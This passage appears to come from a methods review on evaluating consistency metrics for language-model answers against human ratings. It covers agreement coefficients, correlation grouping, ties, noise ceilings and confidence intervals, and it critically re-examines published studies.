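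Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, treated extra detail more strictly. Their raters read part of a conversation and compared two continuations, one by a professional writer and the other usually by a language model. They rated how much they agreed that the two had the same content, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the second text contained everything in the first plus some relevant detail, they could give it no more than 3. The longer HIV answer would count as fully equivalent under one set of instructions but score at most 3 under the other. Raters also had to give unreadable text a 3, so that score could mean either that the second text added detail or that a text was unreadable.

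Some studies leave out the question. Wu and colleagues, for example, told raters to compare two texts and did not mention the prompt. This can work when the answers are full sentences, but a rater who doesn't know the question has to guess which details matter.

### Crowd workers and experts

Most researchers recruit crowd workers, people who do small tasks online for a fee, and the choice of platform can greatly affect how well the ratings agree. Agirre and colleagues first tried CrowdFlower, with a template that had worked well the year before, but the average correlation between one source of ratings and the rest was only 0.23. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they admitted only workers with a strong record, it was 0.74. They also hid a pair with a known score in every batch of five to identify careless workers and remove their ratings.

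Some crowd workers rate carelessly even on good platforms. In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues had 20 workers rate pairs of identical answers. Seventeen gave the correct score of 5, and the other three gave 4, 3 and 0.

Crowd workers may also lack the knowledge that a judgement requires. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, while hydroxyzine and hydralazine are different drugs with similar names. A pharmacist would get both pairs right, but many other people would not. Experts cost more, so studies usually use fewer of them, and Wang and colleagues mention a clinical dataset that relied on two. Experts are the better choice for judging whether two answers would lead to the same treatment, but their knowledge could be a disadvantage in judging whether patients would notice a difference.

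Language can also affect ratings. When Wang and colleagues had 200 Chinese sentence pairs translated into English, native English speakers' ratings of the translations were more spread out than native Chinese speakers' ratings of the originals. Only five English speakers took part, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that ratings remain valid after translation.

### Inter-rater agreement

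Two people who label pairs by tossing a coin will agree half the time. Researchers therefore usually report inter-rater agreement with a correction for chance. One such measure is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the raters had assigned the same labels at random. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance.

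Suppose three people label ten answer pairs as "same" or "different". All three call five of the pairs the same and another three different. On the last two, they split two to one in favour of "same". Three raters can be matched up in three ways, and on a split pair only one of the three matches agrees, so

P = (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3)/10 = 0.867

Of the 30 labels, 19 are "same" and 11 are "different", so

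Pₑ = (19/30)² + (11/30)² = 0.536

and κ = 0.331/0.464 = 0.71.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 1 − 0.867 = 0.133. Dₑ is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from the 30, which is 2 × 19 × 11/(30 × 29) = 0.480. This gives an alpha of 0.72, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible because it still works when each person has rated only some of the pairs, and it can treat large disagreements as worse than small ones. The usual version for numerical scores squares the difference, so the difference between a 5 and a 3 counts four times as much as the difference between a 5 and a 4.

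Both coefficients depend heavily on how common each label is. In the study by Bulian and colleagues, raters considered 55% of the answers equivalent, and two ratings of the same answer agreed 92% of the time. Chance agreement would be 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so kappa would be 0.415/0.495 = 0.84. Bulian and colleagues report the same value for alpha, which is above the customary minimum of 0.8.

Suppose that two raters again agree on 92% of answer pairs, but the model is so consistent that each rater calls 95% of the pairs the same. Chance agreement rises to 0.905, and kappa falls to 0.16. Out of 100 pairs, both raters say "same" for 91 and "different" for one, and they disagree on eight. They therefore agree on only one of the nine pairs that at least one of them calls different. The low kappa is a useful warning because the ratings are meant to test whether software can detect inconsistent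 answers, and these raters mostly disagree about which answers are inconsistent.

With so few pairs labelled different, however, a single label can change kappa a lot. If the raters had agreed that one more of the nine pairs was different, kappa would have doubled to 0.33. A better design would include more pairs that are likely to differ in meaning and report raw agreement separately for each label.

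For similar reasons, coefficients from different studies are hard to compare. Subasic and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.33, and all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The five-point scale may partly explain the low kappa, because the ordinary form of kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. Wu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.72, but they calculated it after removing the highest and lowest rating for each pair of texts. Those ratings are the most likely to differ, so the alpha for all the ratings was probably lower. Experts don't always agree more closely, and Wang and colleagues cite kappas of 0.60 and 0.67 for two clinical datasets.

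High agreement also doesn't establish validity. If every rater gave the contradictory sentences about the nest a 2, they would agree perfectly, but 0.4 would still be the wrong score for a measure of equivalence.

### When disagreement is real

Some disagreement between raters reflects real differences in how people understand a text, though researchers have often treated it as noise. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, studied human judgements about whether one text follows from another, which is also what an entailment model predicts. Disagreements often persisted when they collected more ratings or varied how much context the raters saw. They argue that software should predict the whole distribution of human judgements instead of a single label.

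Wang and colleagues found something similar for the six-level scale. They trained four professional raters with expertise in linguistics, who then rated almost 15,000 pairs of Chinese sentences. On about 60% of the pairs, the standard deviation of the four ratings was at most half a point. Another 15 people then rated the remaining 6,051 pairs. In a sample of 100 of these pairs, the ratings from all 19 raters were still widely spread.

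This persistence is weaker evidence than it might seem, because careless ratings would also stay spread out as more people gave them. Stronger evidence is that a new group of people disagreed about the same pairs. The average standard deviation fell from 0.76 among the first four raters to 0.42 among the next 15, but some fall was expected because the researchers had selected these pairs for their high spread, part of which would have been chance. On 87% of the pairs, the spread was still above 0.27, the average for the uncontested pairs, although selection had lowered that average. So the original disagreement was probably part noise and part real.

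In a test set of 2,000 contested pairs, raters divided into two camps on only about 11%, where the ratings had a substantial second peak. On most of the others, ratings were spread around a single value. The researchers had looked for ambiguous material, such as single sentences taken out of talks, so contested pairs are probably less common in ordinary text.

In the more recent conversation study, Subasic and colleagues included some continuations that were random and some that rephrased the writer's text. Raters agreed most on these. This is consistent with people easily recognising texts that are unrelated or nearly identical, and disagreeing mostly about those in between. Unfortunately, many pairs of answers from the same model probably fall in between, since both address the same question.

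Combining the ratings into one number hides disagreement between raters. Wang and colleagues give three example sets of ratings that all average 3.0. In the first, all five raters give a 3. In the second, one gives a 1 and four give a 3.5. In the third, the ratings are 2, 4, 2, 4 and 3. A majority vote also hides disagreement. If three of five people think that "See a doctor today" and "See a doctor soon" are equivalent, the human reference label will be "same", just as if all five thought so. A metric that scores them as different will be marked wrong, although two of the five raters would agree with it. Disagreement between raters also limits how closely any metric can match their ratings.

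Averaging is still useful when the differences between raters are mistakes. In Agirre and colleagues' Spanish task, two graduate students' ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other, but at 0.82 and 0.74 with the crowd workers' average, presumably because individual workers' errors had partly cancelled out. It therefore seems sensible to use averages but also publish the individual ratings, and to report results for contested pairs separately. Contested pairs also need more raters. Wang and colleagues found that four were enough for uncontested pairs, but the average and spread for contested pairs kept changing until there were about 15.

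### Checking reworded prompts

Reworded prompts need human checks too. If a program rewords "What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen?" as "How much ibuprofen should I take each day?", a good model should give different answers, but a consistency metric would lower its score for doing so.

Faghih and colleagues checked about 1,250 pairs of questions for a study published in July 2026. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which followed in October, reports a check of 1,072 pairs. In both studies, a language model wrote the rewordings and automatic filters screened them. In the July study, the model that wrote the rewordings was also one of the filters. People then said whether the two questions in each pair "ask the exact same thing", meaning that either could replace the other without changing the answer. The percentages show how often people agreed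 with the filter.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Agreement, July | Agreement, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 460 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 232 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 380 | 92.4% | 97.7% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths problems) | 180 | 94.6% | not included |

The two checks very probably share most of their data. Both use the same number of pairs for each of the three benchmarks they have in common, and their percentages match for two of the three. They should therefore count as one piece of evidence, not two.

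The exception is GSM8K, where a stricter filter seems to explain the increase. In July, Faghih and colleagues reported that agreement rose from 92.4% to about 97.7% when a second LLM judge also had to approve each rewording. Oddly, the number of pairs stayed at 380, though a stricter filter should have rejected some of them. Perhaps a pair counts as agreement when the filter and the person both reject it. If so, 97.7% would not be the share of good rewordings among those the filter kept.

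Neither check measured agreement between raters. Five people divided the pairs among them, and each pair got only one judgement, so we can't know whether a second person would have agreed. Faghih and colleagues stated in October that their figures don't measure this. Even with second judgements, raw agreement would have needed a correction for chance, because two people who each accepted a random 97% of the rewordings would agree on 94% of them.

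The percentages also don't show how many good rewordings the filters discarded. On GSM8K, also requiring approval from a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, cut the average number of rewordings per question by 48%, from 8.4 to 4.4. But people had disagreed with the original filter on only 7.6% of the pairs they checked. If those pairs were typical, people would have accepted at least five out of six of the discarded rewordings. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the average fell only to 7.3, so the loss depends heavily on the choice of judge.

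Filtering out good rewordings could make a model look more consistent than it is. A judge may be more likely to reject unusual phrasings, and those may also be most likely to change a model's answer. Faghih and colleagues accept that their filtered questions don't cover all the ways people ask things, and describe the inconsistency they measured as a lower bound.

Faulty rewordings have the opposite effect, and even a low error rate can affect many sets. If 3% of rewordings are faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that a set of five contains at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. For a set of ten, it is 26%. If the faults are concentrated in a few difficult questions, fewer sets will contain one, but those sets may contain several.

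How much this matters depends on the score. A perfectly consistent model, whose answers change whenever a rewording changes the meaning, would get 86% instead of 100% if the score is the share of questions on which all five answers agree. Its pairwise agreement would fall only to about 94%, because a single faulty rewording affects four of the ten pairs. Using the same rewordings for every model makes the comparison fairer, but a model that wrongly keeps its answer when the meaning changes will still score higher than one that correctly changes it.

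People usually don't need to check every rewording by hand, which would be expensive. A faulty rewording can lower the score only if the model's answer changes, so people could check just the prompts whose answers differ from the rest. Ideally, at least two people would check each prompt without seeing the answers, because a rater who has seen two conflicting answers may look for a difference between the questions.

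## How agreement between a metric and people is calculated

Once people have rated a set of answer pairs, researchers score the same pairs with the agreement function and compare the two sets of scores. They usually report the result as a correlation. The correlation depends on the metric, but also on which pairs the researchers chose, how they grouped them and how many people rated each pair.

### Correlation and error

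Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line on a graph of metric scores against human scores:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(zᵢ − z̄) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

where xᵢ is the metric's score for pair i, zᵢ is the average human rating, and x̄ and z̄ are the means. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

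Spearman's correlation, ρ, applies Pearson's formula to the ranks of the scores, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose people rate five answer pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the metric gives them 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.95. Both put the pairs in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1, but Pearson's is only 0.78. Wu and colleagues chose Spearman's because their raters used a six-level scale and they did not want to assume a linear relationship. This seems sensible, since the step from 2 to 3 on such a scale may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Pearson's correlation is also sensitive to extreme values. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which adding one very high point to noisy data raises Pearson's correlation to 0.99.

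Both correlations ignore the level of the scores. Suppose the human ratings of four pairs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the metric's scores are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. Both correlations are 1, yet the average similarity is 0.50 according to people and 0.915 according to the metric. Mean squared error detects this:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − zᵢ)²

The error here is 0.22. A metric that gave every pair the same score of 0.5 would have an error of only 0.05, so a low error doesn't show that a metric can tell pairs apart.

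Mean squared error also requires both sets of scores to be on the same scale. Wu and colleagues compared human scores with the highest token entropy in each answer and with the average token probability. Entropy had the stronger Spearman correlation (0.75 versus 0.69) but a far larger error (3.88 versus 0.04). Much of that error probably comes from the difference in scale, because entropy can rise well above 1 and a probability can't. Fitting a straight line to some of the human ratings would put entropy on the right scale without changing the strength of either correlation.

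Someone who wants to find the prompts on which a model is least consistent only needs a metric that ranks prompts in the same order as people do. The metric's values also need to match people's judgements if a company requires a score of at least 0.9, or tells customers that 90% of a model's answers agree.

### How easy pairs inflate a correlation

Suppose people rank five answer pairs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from least to most similar, and the metric ranks them 2, 5, 3, 1, 4. When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation has a shorter formula, in which d is the difference between a pair's two ranks:

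ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0

The metric's order is no better than chance. Now add five pairs in which the two answers are identical, so that people and the metric both give them the top score. They share places six to ten, and each gets the average rank of 8. Spearman's correlation over all ten pairs is 62.5/72.5 = 0.86. (The shorter formula would give 0.88, because it isn't exact when there are ties.)

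The metric can't order the five pairs that require any judgement, yet its correlation of 0.86 would look excellent in a paper. A program that only checked whether two strings were identical could have placed the other five at the top. Adding pairs of completely unrelated answers also inflates the correlation, because nearly any metric would put them at the bottom.

Identical answers are common. Of the 4,500 answer pairs that Wu and colleagues generated, 1,562 either contained two identical answers or repeated another pair, and people did not rate these separately. The researchers' description suggests that they put these pairs back with their obvious scores before calculating the correlations, which would have raised them. The pattern across models is consistent with this. Only 52% of Gemma's pairs and 56% of Llama's were unique, and on short reading-comprehension questions the metrics' correlations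 with human ratings were between 0.82 and 0.91 for those two models. For Mistral, 89% of pairs were unique, and the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.66. Mistral also wrote longer answers, which may be harder to compare, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation.

A test can include identical pairs, since a consistency metric has to score them too. But it makes sense to report the correlation without them as well, because metrics differ on the pairs that are not identical.

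### Pooling and grouping

The answer pairs in a study come from many prompts and often from several models, so there is more than one way to calculate the correlation. Deutsch and colleagues describe three ways for machine translation, where several systems translate the same sentences. Researchers can pool all the translations and calculate one correlation, calculate a correlation for each sentence and average them, or calculate a correlation for each system and average them. For consistency, the equivalents are to pool all answer pairs, to correlate within each prompt, or to correlate within each model.

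The results can differ a lot. In this example, prompt A is a factual question with similar answers, and prompt B is an open question with varied answers.

| | Human scores | Metric scores | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | −1 |
| Prompt B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −1 |
| Both, pooled | all six | all six | 0.86 |

The metric puts the answers to each prompt in exactly the wrong order. The pooled correlation is high only because the metric gives higher scores to the factual question.

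*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) describes a metric that scores translations using only the original sentence. Its pooled correlation with human scores was 0.262, which placed it 13th of 26 metrics, ahead of several that do use the translations. Among translations of the same sentence, its correlation was 0. It had presumably learned which sentences are hard to translate. A consistency metric could similarly get a positive pooled correlation by predicting from the prompt how varied the answers would be.

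Pooling can also make a metric look worse than it is. If an agreement function gives lower scores to all pairs of long answers, and some prompts get longer answers than others, the function might order the pairs perfectly within every prompt but still have a low pooled correlation.

An agreement function determines which answers to the same question match, so correlation within prompts seems the best test of it. Pooled correlation is more relevant for comparing prompts. Researchers can also average the scores for each model before correlating them, which tests whether a metric ranks models correctly.

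In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared 12 combinations of a way to group scores and a correlation coefficient, using 30 sets of human quality ratings. Changing the grouping usually altered the ranking of metrics more than changing the coefficient did. When OpenAI's GPT-4o scored texts from 0 to 100, its average correlation with human ratings was 0.92 when calculated on system averages, 0.55 when calculated on all texts pooled together and 0.37 when calculated within systems. A paper could report any of these figures as the correlation with human judgement.

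Gao and colleagues found that pooled Pearson correlations gave the most stable rankings and best distinguished between metrics. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and the metric that doesn't use the translation would still be ranked too high.

Dilanni and Deutsch propose a compromise called Pairwise Difference Pearson. Applied to consistency, it would take every two answer pairs from the same prompt and subtract one human score from the other, then do the same with the metric's scores. It would then pool these differences across prompts and calculate one Pearson correlation. If every prompt has the same number of answer pairs, this is equivalent to subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and pooling the remainders. Differences between prompts disappear, so the example in the table gets −1, and a metric that depends only on the prompt gets 0.

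This also solves a problem with averaging the correlations from separate prompts. Suppose people rate every answer pair for one prompt 5, except one pair they rate 4.8. In an ordinary average, that prompt counts as much as one whose ratings run from 0 to 5. Under the new measure it hardly counts, because its ratings differ so little.

As evidence for their proposed measure, Dilanni and Deutsch treated repeat rounds of human scoring as metrics. On English-to-German translations, these rounds came first and second under their measure, but fifth and eighth under a measure based on rankings. This supports the proposal if people judge translations better than every metric does, as Dilanni and Deutsch assume. The measure's main weakness is that one extreme score can change it a lot, as with other Pearson correlations.

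*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a practical meaning to the correlation between human and automatic score differences. When someone estimates the gap between two systems by combining a few human ratings with many automatic scores, the square of this correlation is approximately the share of human ratings that the metric saves. A correlation of 0.6 would save about 36%. Because squaring removes the sign, a metric whose score differences consistently ran opposite to the human ones would save just as many.

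### Ties

Human ratings contain many ties, especially when there are only two labels or six levels. These ties can lower a correlation even when the metric is as good as it could be. Suppose people label five pairs "different" and five "same", and a metric scores every "same" pair above every "different" pair, with no ties. Spearman's correlation is only 0.87, because the metric also ranks the pairs within each label, where the human ratings are tied.

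Kendall's correlation, τ, makes the treatment of ties explicit. It takes two answer pairs at a time and checks whether people and the metric put them in the same order. The simplest version is

τ = (C − D)/N

where C is the number of comparisons in the same order, D the number in opposite orders, and N the total number of comparisons. A tie counts towards neither C nor D. Deutsch and colleagues compare six existing versions, which variously ignore ties, adjust for them or penalise them. None directly rewards a metric for giving equal scores to two items that people also scored equally. This matters because in one of their datasets, people's scores were tied in 53% of comparisons.

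They recommend a simpler measure:

accuracy = (C + T)/N

where T is the number of comparisons that are ties for both people and the metric. It is easy to interpret, but it doesn't remove the effect of easy pairs. In the example with five difficult pairs, C is 5 out of 10 comparisons, so the accuracy is 0.50. Adding the five identical pairs gives 30 comparisons in the same order, 5 in opposite orders and 10 shared ties, for an accuracy of 40/45 = 0.89.

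The accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. On the dataset with 53% ties, a metric that gave every translation the same score would be 53.4% accurate, while the best real metric reached 60.5%.

Metrics based on embeddings rarely produce exact ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a margin, and choose the margin that gives the highest accuracy. This makes comparisons between metrics fairer, but the best margin for one dataset may not suit another. The best margin changed considerably between two years of Chinese-to-English data, perhaps because the share of ties rose from 23% to 41%.

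If people give the same rating to every answer pair for a prompt, the human scores have no variance and the correlation within that prompt is undefined. Software then usually leaves the prompt out of the average. This excludes the prompts on which the model was perfectly consistent, so a consistency metric that wrongly scores those answers as inconsistent doesn't get a lower correlation for the error.

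The correlation is also undefined when all the metric's scores for a prompt are equal. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can inflate a metric's average correlation. They rounded one metric's scores into a few broad bands, which produced ties on many difficult sentences and removed them from the average, and the average rose sharply. In a real comparison, the metric MaTESe appeared better than Metric-X, by 0.281 to 0.270. But MaTESe had defined correlations for only 773 sentences, against 1,133 for Metric-X, and on those 773 Metric-X was ahead, at 0.296 to 0.281. Anyone who reports an average of correlations should therefore say how many prompts it covers, and compare metrics on the same prompts.

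### The ceiling from rater noise

Even a perfect metric can't have a correlation of 1 with noisy ratings. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) makes this point about averages for whole systems, and it also applies to individual answer pairs.

To calculate the limit, suppose each rating is the pair's true value plus random noise. The true value here means the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. Let V be the variance of the true values and E the variance of the noise. The expected correlation between two single raters is

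R₁ = V/(V + E)

which is the repeatability of one rater. Averaging n raters divides the noise variance by n, so the repeatability of the average is

Rₙ = V/(V + E/n) = nR₁/(1 + (n − 1)R₁)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. A perfect metric returns the true values. Their covariance with the average rating is V, so the correlation is V/√(V(V + E/n)) = √Rₙ. This is the ceiling on a metric's correlation with the average rating. *SCRIBE* (2026) calculates it the same way for human ratings of meaning.

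If the reliability of a single rater, R₁, is 0.5 and five people rate each pair, the reliability of their average rating is R₅ = 2.5/3 = 0.83. The highest correlation a metric can be expected to reach with that average is √0.83 = 0.91. Rater noise multiplies an imperfect metric's correlation by the same factor, so an observed correlation of 0.75 corresponds to 0.75/0.91 = 0.82 with the true values. The same metric would have different observed correlations in studies with different numbers of raters.

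| Raters per pair | Repeatability of their average | Ceiling | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The correction helps to show whether a low correlation comes from the metric or the ratings. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, compared software's estimates of how safe streets looked with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.262 and the ceiling was 0.737. The corrected value is still only 0.36, so disagreement between raters explains little of the low correlation.

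The ceiling is higher than the level a single rater typically reaches. If R₁ is 0.5, one rater's expected correlation with the average of five others is √(0.5 × 0.83) = 0.65. A metric with a correlation of 0.75 would match that average better than a typical rater does, but less well than a perfect metric would. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) gives a more extreme case. With 80 raters of spoken fluency, the ceiling was 0.99, but a single rater's correlation with the average was about 0.62. Outperforming a single human rater can therefore be a fairly low standard.

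The correction relies on several assumptions. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), on measurements of brain activity, notes that both common ways of estimating a ceiling assume independent noise with the same variance throughout. For answer pairs this is doubtful, because people agree more about identical or unrelated texts than about those in between. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, allows the noise and the number of raters to vary:

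ceiling = √(1 − A/B)

A is the average, across items, of the variance of an item's ratings divided by its number of ratings. B is the variance of the items' average ratings. Cumlin suggests at least 50 items with three ratings each. On film ratings, where the number of raters varied widely, the ratings from two separate groups correlated at 0.73. A standard coefficient put the repeatability at 0.90, while Cumlin's method put it at 0.72.

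Neither method can detect a mistake that all the raters share. If most raters think hydroxyzine and hydralazine are the same drug, their agreement raises the ceiling, and a metric that makes the same mistake gets a better correlation. Both methods also treat real disagreement about meaning as noise.

A ceiling calculated after removing extreme ratings, as Wu and colleagues did, would probably be too high. The formula is exact only for Pearson's correlation, so using it with Spearman's gives an approximation. If a small study underestimates the ceiling by chance, the corrected value will be too high and can exceed 1. It is therefore best to report the observed correlation and the ceiling alongside the corrected value.

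A metric can also be noisy, especially if it is an LLM judge. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) allows for this by lowering the ceiling to the square root of the product of the human repeatability and the model's. If the human figure is 0.83 and a judge's is 0.69, the ceiling becomes 0.76, and an observed correlation of 0.75 looks almost perfect. This is too generous for choosing a metric, because although users can't remove the raters' noise from a study, the judge's noise will affect their own results whenever they run it, unless they average several runs.

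### Narrow ranges

A correlation also depends on how much the answer pairs differ from one another. Suppose a metric's scores equal the true similarity plus some random error, and their correlation with the true similarity is 0.80. If a second set of pairs has half the spread in true similarity and the metric's typical error stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.55, while the mean squared error does not change.

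The ceiling falls as well. If a single rater's repeatability was 0.5 in the first set, it is 0.2 in the second, and the ceiling for five raters falls from 0.91 to 0.75. The observed correlation would then drop from 0.73 to 0.41, even though neither the metric nor the raters had become less accurate on any pair. So a ceiling calculated on one set of pairs shouldn't be used to correct a correlation measured on another.

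Cumlin found a similar pattern with software that predicts people's ratings of speech quality. The correlation was 0.87 and the ceiling 0.95 over all recordings, but 0.62 and 0.82 for clean recordings alone. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.92 and 0.76, so rater noise explains only part of the drop in correlation. The rest could come from the narrower range, or the software could be worse at judging clean speech.

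Researchers can also widen the range by choosing which texts people rate. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (2021), Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared two sets of human ratings of summaries. Metrics generally correlated more strongly with human ratings in the set whose creators deliberately included summaries with high and low automatic scores than in the set whose summaries were chosen at random. They suspect the deliberate mixture made the summaries easier to score. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), they found that ROUGE's correlation with human ratings was close to 0 among systems with similar ROUGE scores.

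The models that a company is seriously considering may all be quite consistent, so a correlation from a mixture of good and poor models is weak evidence that the metric can separate the good ones. The test pairs should have roughly the same spread of similarity as the answers the metric will score.

### Confidence intervals

Ten answers to a prompt make 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each answer appears in nine pairs, so one strange answer affects nine scores, and anything unusual about the prompt can affect all 45. A study with 100 such prompts has 4,500 pairs but only 100 independent groups.

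The usual formula for a 95% interval around a Pearson correlation is

tanh(arctanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

For a correlation of 0.80 across 100 prompts, with one consistency score per prompt, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.72 to 0.86. A standard adjustment for Spearman's correlation widens it slightly, to between 0.70 and 0.87. If the correlation of 0.80 were instead calculated over the 4,500 answer pairs, treating them as independent would give an interval of 0.79 to 0.81, which is far too narrow.

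The formula also assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, which is unlikely when many of them are close to the maximum. Bootstrapping avoids this assumption. For a study with 100 prompts, a program draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answer pairs from each prompt it draws. It calculates the correlation and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these correlations form the interval. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) resamples whole conversations, which keeps all eight ratings of a conversation together.

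To compare two metrics, the program should calculate the difference between their correlations in each sample. Both metrics score the same prompts, so their separate intervals can overlap even when one metric reliably correlates better with human judgement.

Resampling prompts accounts for uncertainty about prompts, but not about models. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) tested confidence intervals for summarisation metrics by splitting both the documents and the systems in half, then checking whether an interval from one half contained the correlation in the other. Nominal 95% intervals for correlations between system averages did so 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only documents, and 82% to 98% of the time when they resampled systems too. Their 95% target was arguably too strict, since the second correlation is also subject to chance and even a correct interval would contain it only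 about 83% of the time. The intervals based on documents alone fell short of 83% as well.

Resampling models works only if there are enough of them. Wu and colleagues had three, each answering different prompts, so an interval from their data describes only how well a metric works for those three models. Even 16 systems may be too few. With 16, Deutsch and colleagues' interval for one version of ROUGE ran from −0.09 to 0.84, using Kendall's correlation between system averages.

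## What comparisons with human ratings have found

Only two research teams appear to have compared several consistency metrics with people's ratings of answer pairs. In both teams' work, the best metrics correlated with human judgement at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Word overlap did badly in one team's studies but almost as well as any other method in the other's.

### Small studies with reworded questions

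Raj and colleagues (2022) took 100 questions from TruthfulQA and had OPT-2.7B answer several rewordings of each. Three volunteers then labelled the 903 resulting answer pairs as consistent if the two answers meant the same thing and inconsistent otherwise. Agreement between the volunteers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.84. Raj and colleagues (2023) did much the same with answers from text-davinci-003, again with three volunteers and 100 questions, and kappa was 0.9. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the volunteers' labels.

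| Metric | 2022, OPT-2.7B | 2023, text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | – | 0.83 |
| Entailment | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | – |
| Paraphrase detector | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Shared names of people, places and so on | 0.15 | 0.14 |

In the 2022 study, the score based on contradiction had a correlation of only −0.28 with the human labels. The correlation is negative because more contradiction means less consistency. Two measures of accuracy each had a correlation of −0.10 with the labels, so the volunteers were not simply calling correct answers consistent.

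These correlations are probably based on 100 observations, not 903, because the same table in the 2022 paper also reports correlations between consistency and accuracy, and accuracy is measured for an answer or a question, not for a pair. With 100 questions, the 95% interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.57 to 0.80. Entailment's lead over BERTScore still looks real. The two metrics correlated at 0.78 with each other, and under a standard test for correlations measured on the same items, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is well below 1%. The gap between BERTScore and the paraphrase detector could easily be due to chance.

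Raj and colleagues (2022) nevertheless recommended the paraphrase detector, partly because BERTScore distinguishes poorly between models. That is a good reason, because a rank correlation calculated on one model's answers can't show whether a metric distinguishes between models.

Semantic entropy has the highest correlation in the table, and it would be natural to credit the entropy formula. But the formula can't be the reason. In the 2023 study each question had four rewordings, and four answers can fall into groups in only five ways:

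| Sizes of the groups | Pairs that agree | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.81 |
| 2, 2 | 2 of 6 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1 of 6 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 6 | 2 |

Entropy puts the five cases in the same order as pairwise agreement, and Spearman's correlation depends only on order. With the same groups, the two formulas would therefore have had the same correlation with human ratings, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.73 must come mostly from the agreement function. Raj and colleagues (2023) used an LLM judge on shortened answers for entropy and a classifier for entailment. Their result is better evidence for LLM judges than for entropy.

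The paper also reports that the correlation for entropy rose to 0.85 after the model chose its final answers from a list of its own earlier ones. These new answers would need their own human labels, but the paper describes only one round of labelling, so it's unclear what the 0.85 was measured against.

### Whether the 2025 correlations are new evidence

Two years later, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, again reported a human study with three volunteers. The correlations were 0.73 for entailment, 0.55 for the paraphrase detector and 0.26 for ROUGE, and the kappa was 0.9. They present these results as confirming the 2022 findings.

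The 2025 paper almost certainly reports the 2023 study again. The kappa, all three correlations and the model are the same. In 2023, text-davinci-003 scored 35.5% on entailment and 53.9% on paraphrase detection before the team's prompting technique, and 84.4% and 88.9% after it. The 2025 paper has the same four numbers, and the four for Flan-T5-XL also match. Yet according to the 2023 paper, text-davinci-003 wrote the rewordings, while according to the 2025 paper, GPT-4 did. New rewordings would have produced new answers, and those are very unlikely to have given the same eight scores to the last digit.

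The correlation of 0.26 is labelled ROUGE-1 in the 2023 paper and ROUGE-L in the 2025 paper, probably because of a mistake in one of them. The 2025 paper also leaves out entropy, the metric that had done best.

The team's work therefore counts as two human studies, not three. The two are not fully independent because they share authors, a benchmark and a method.

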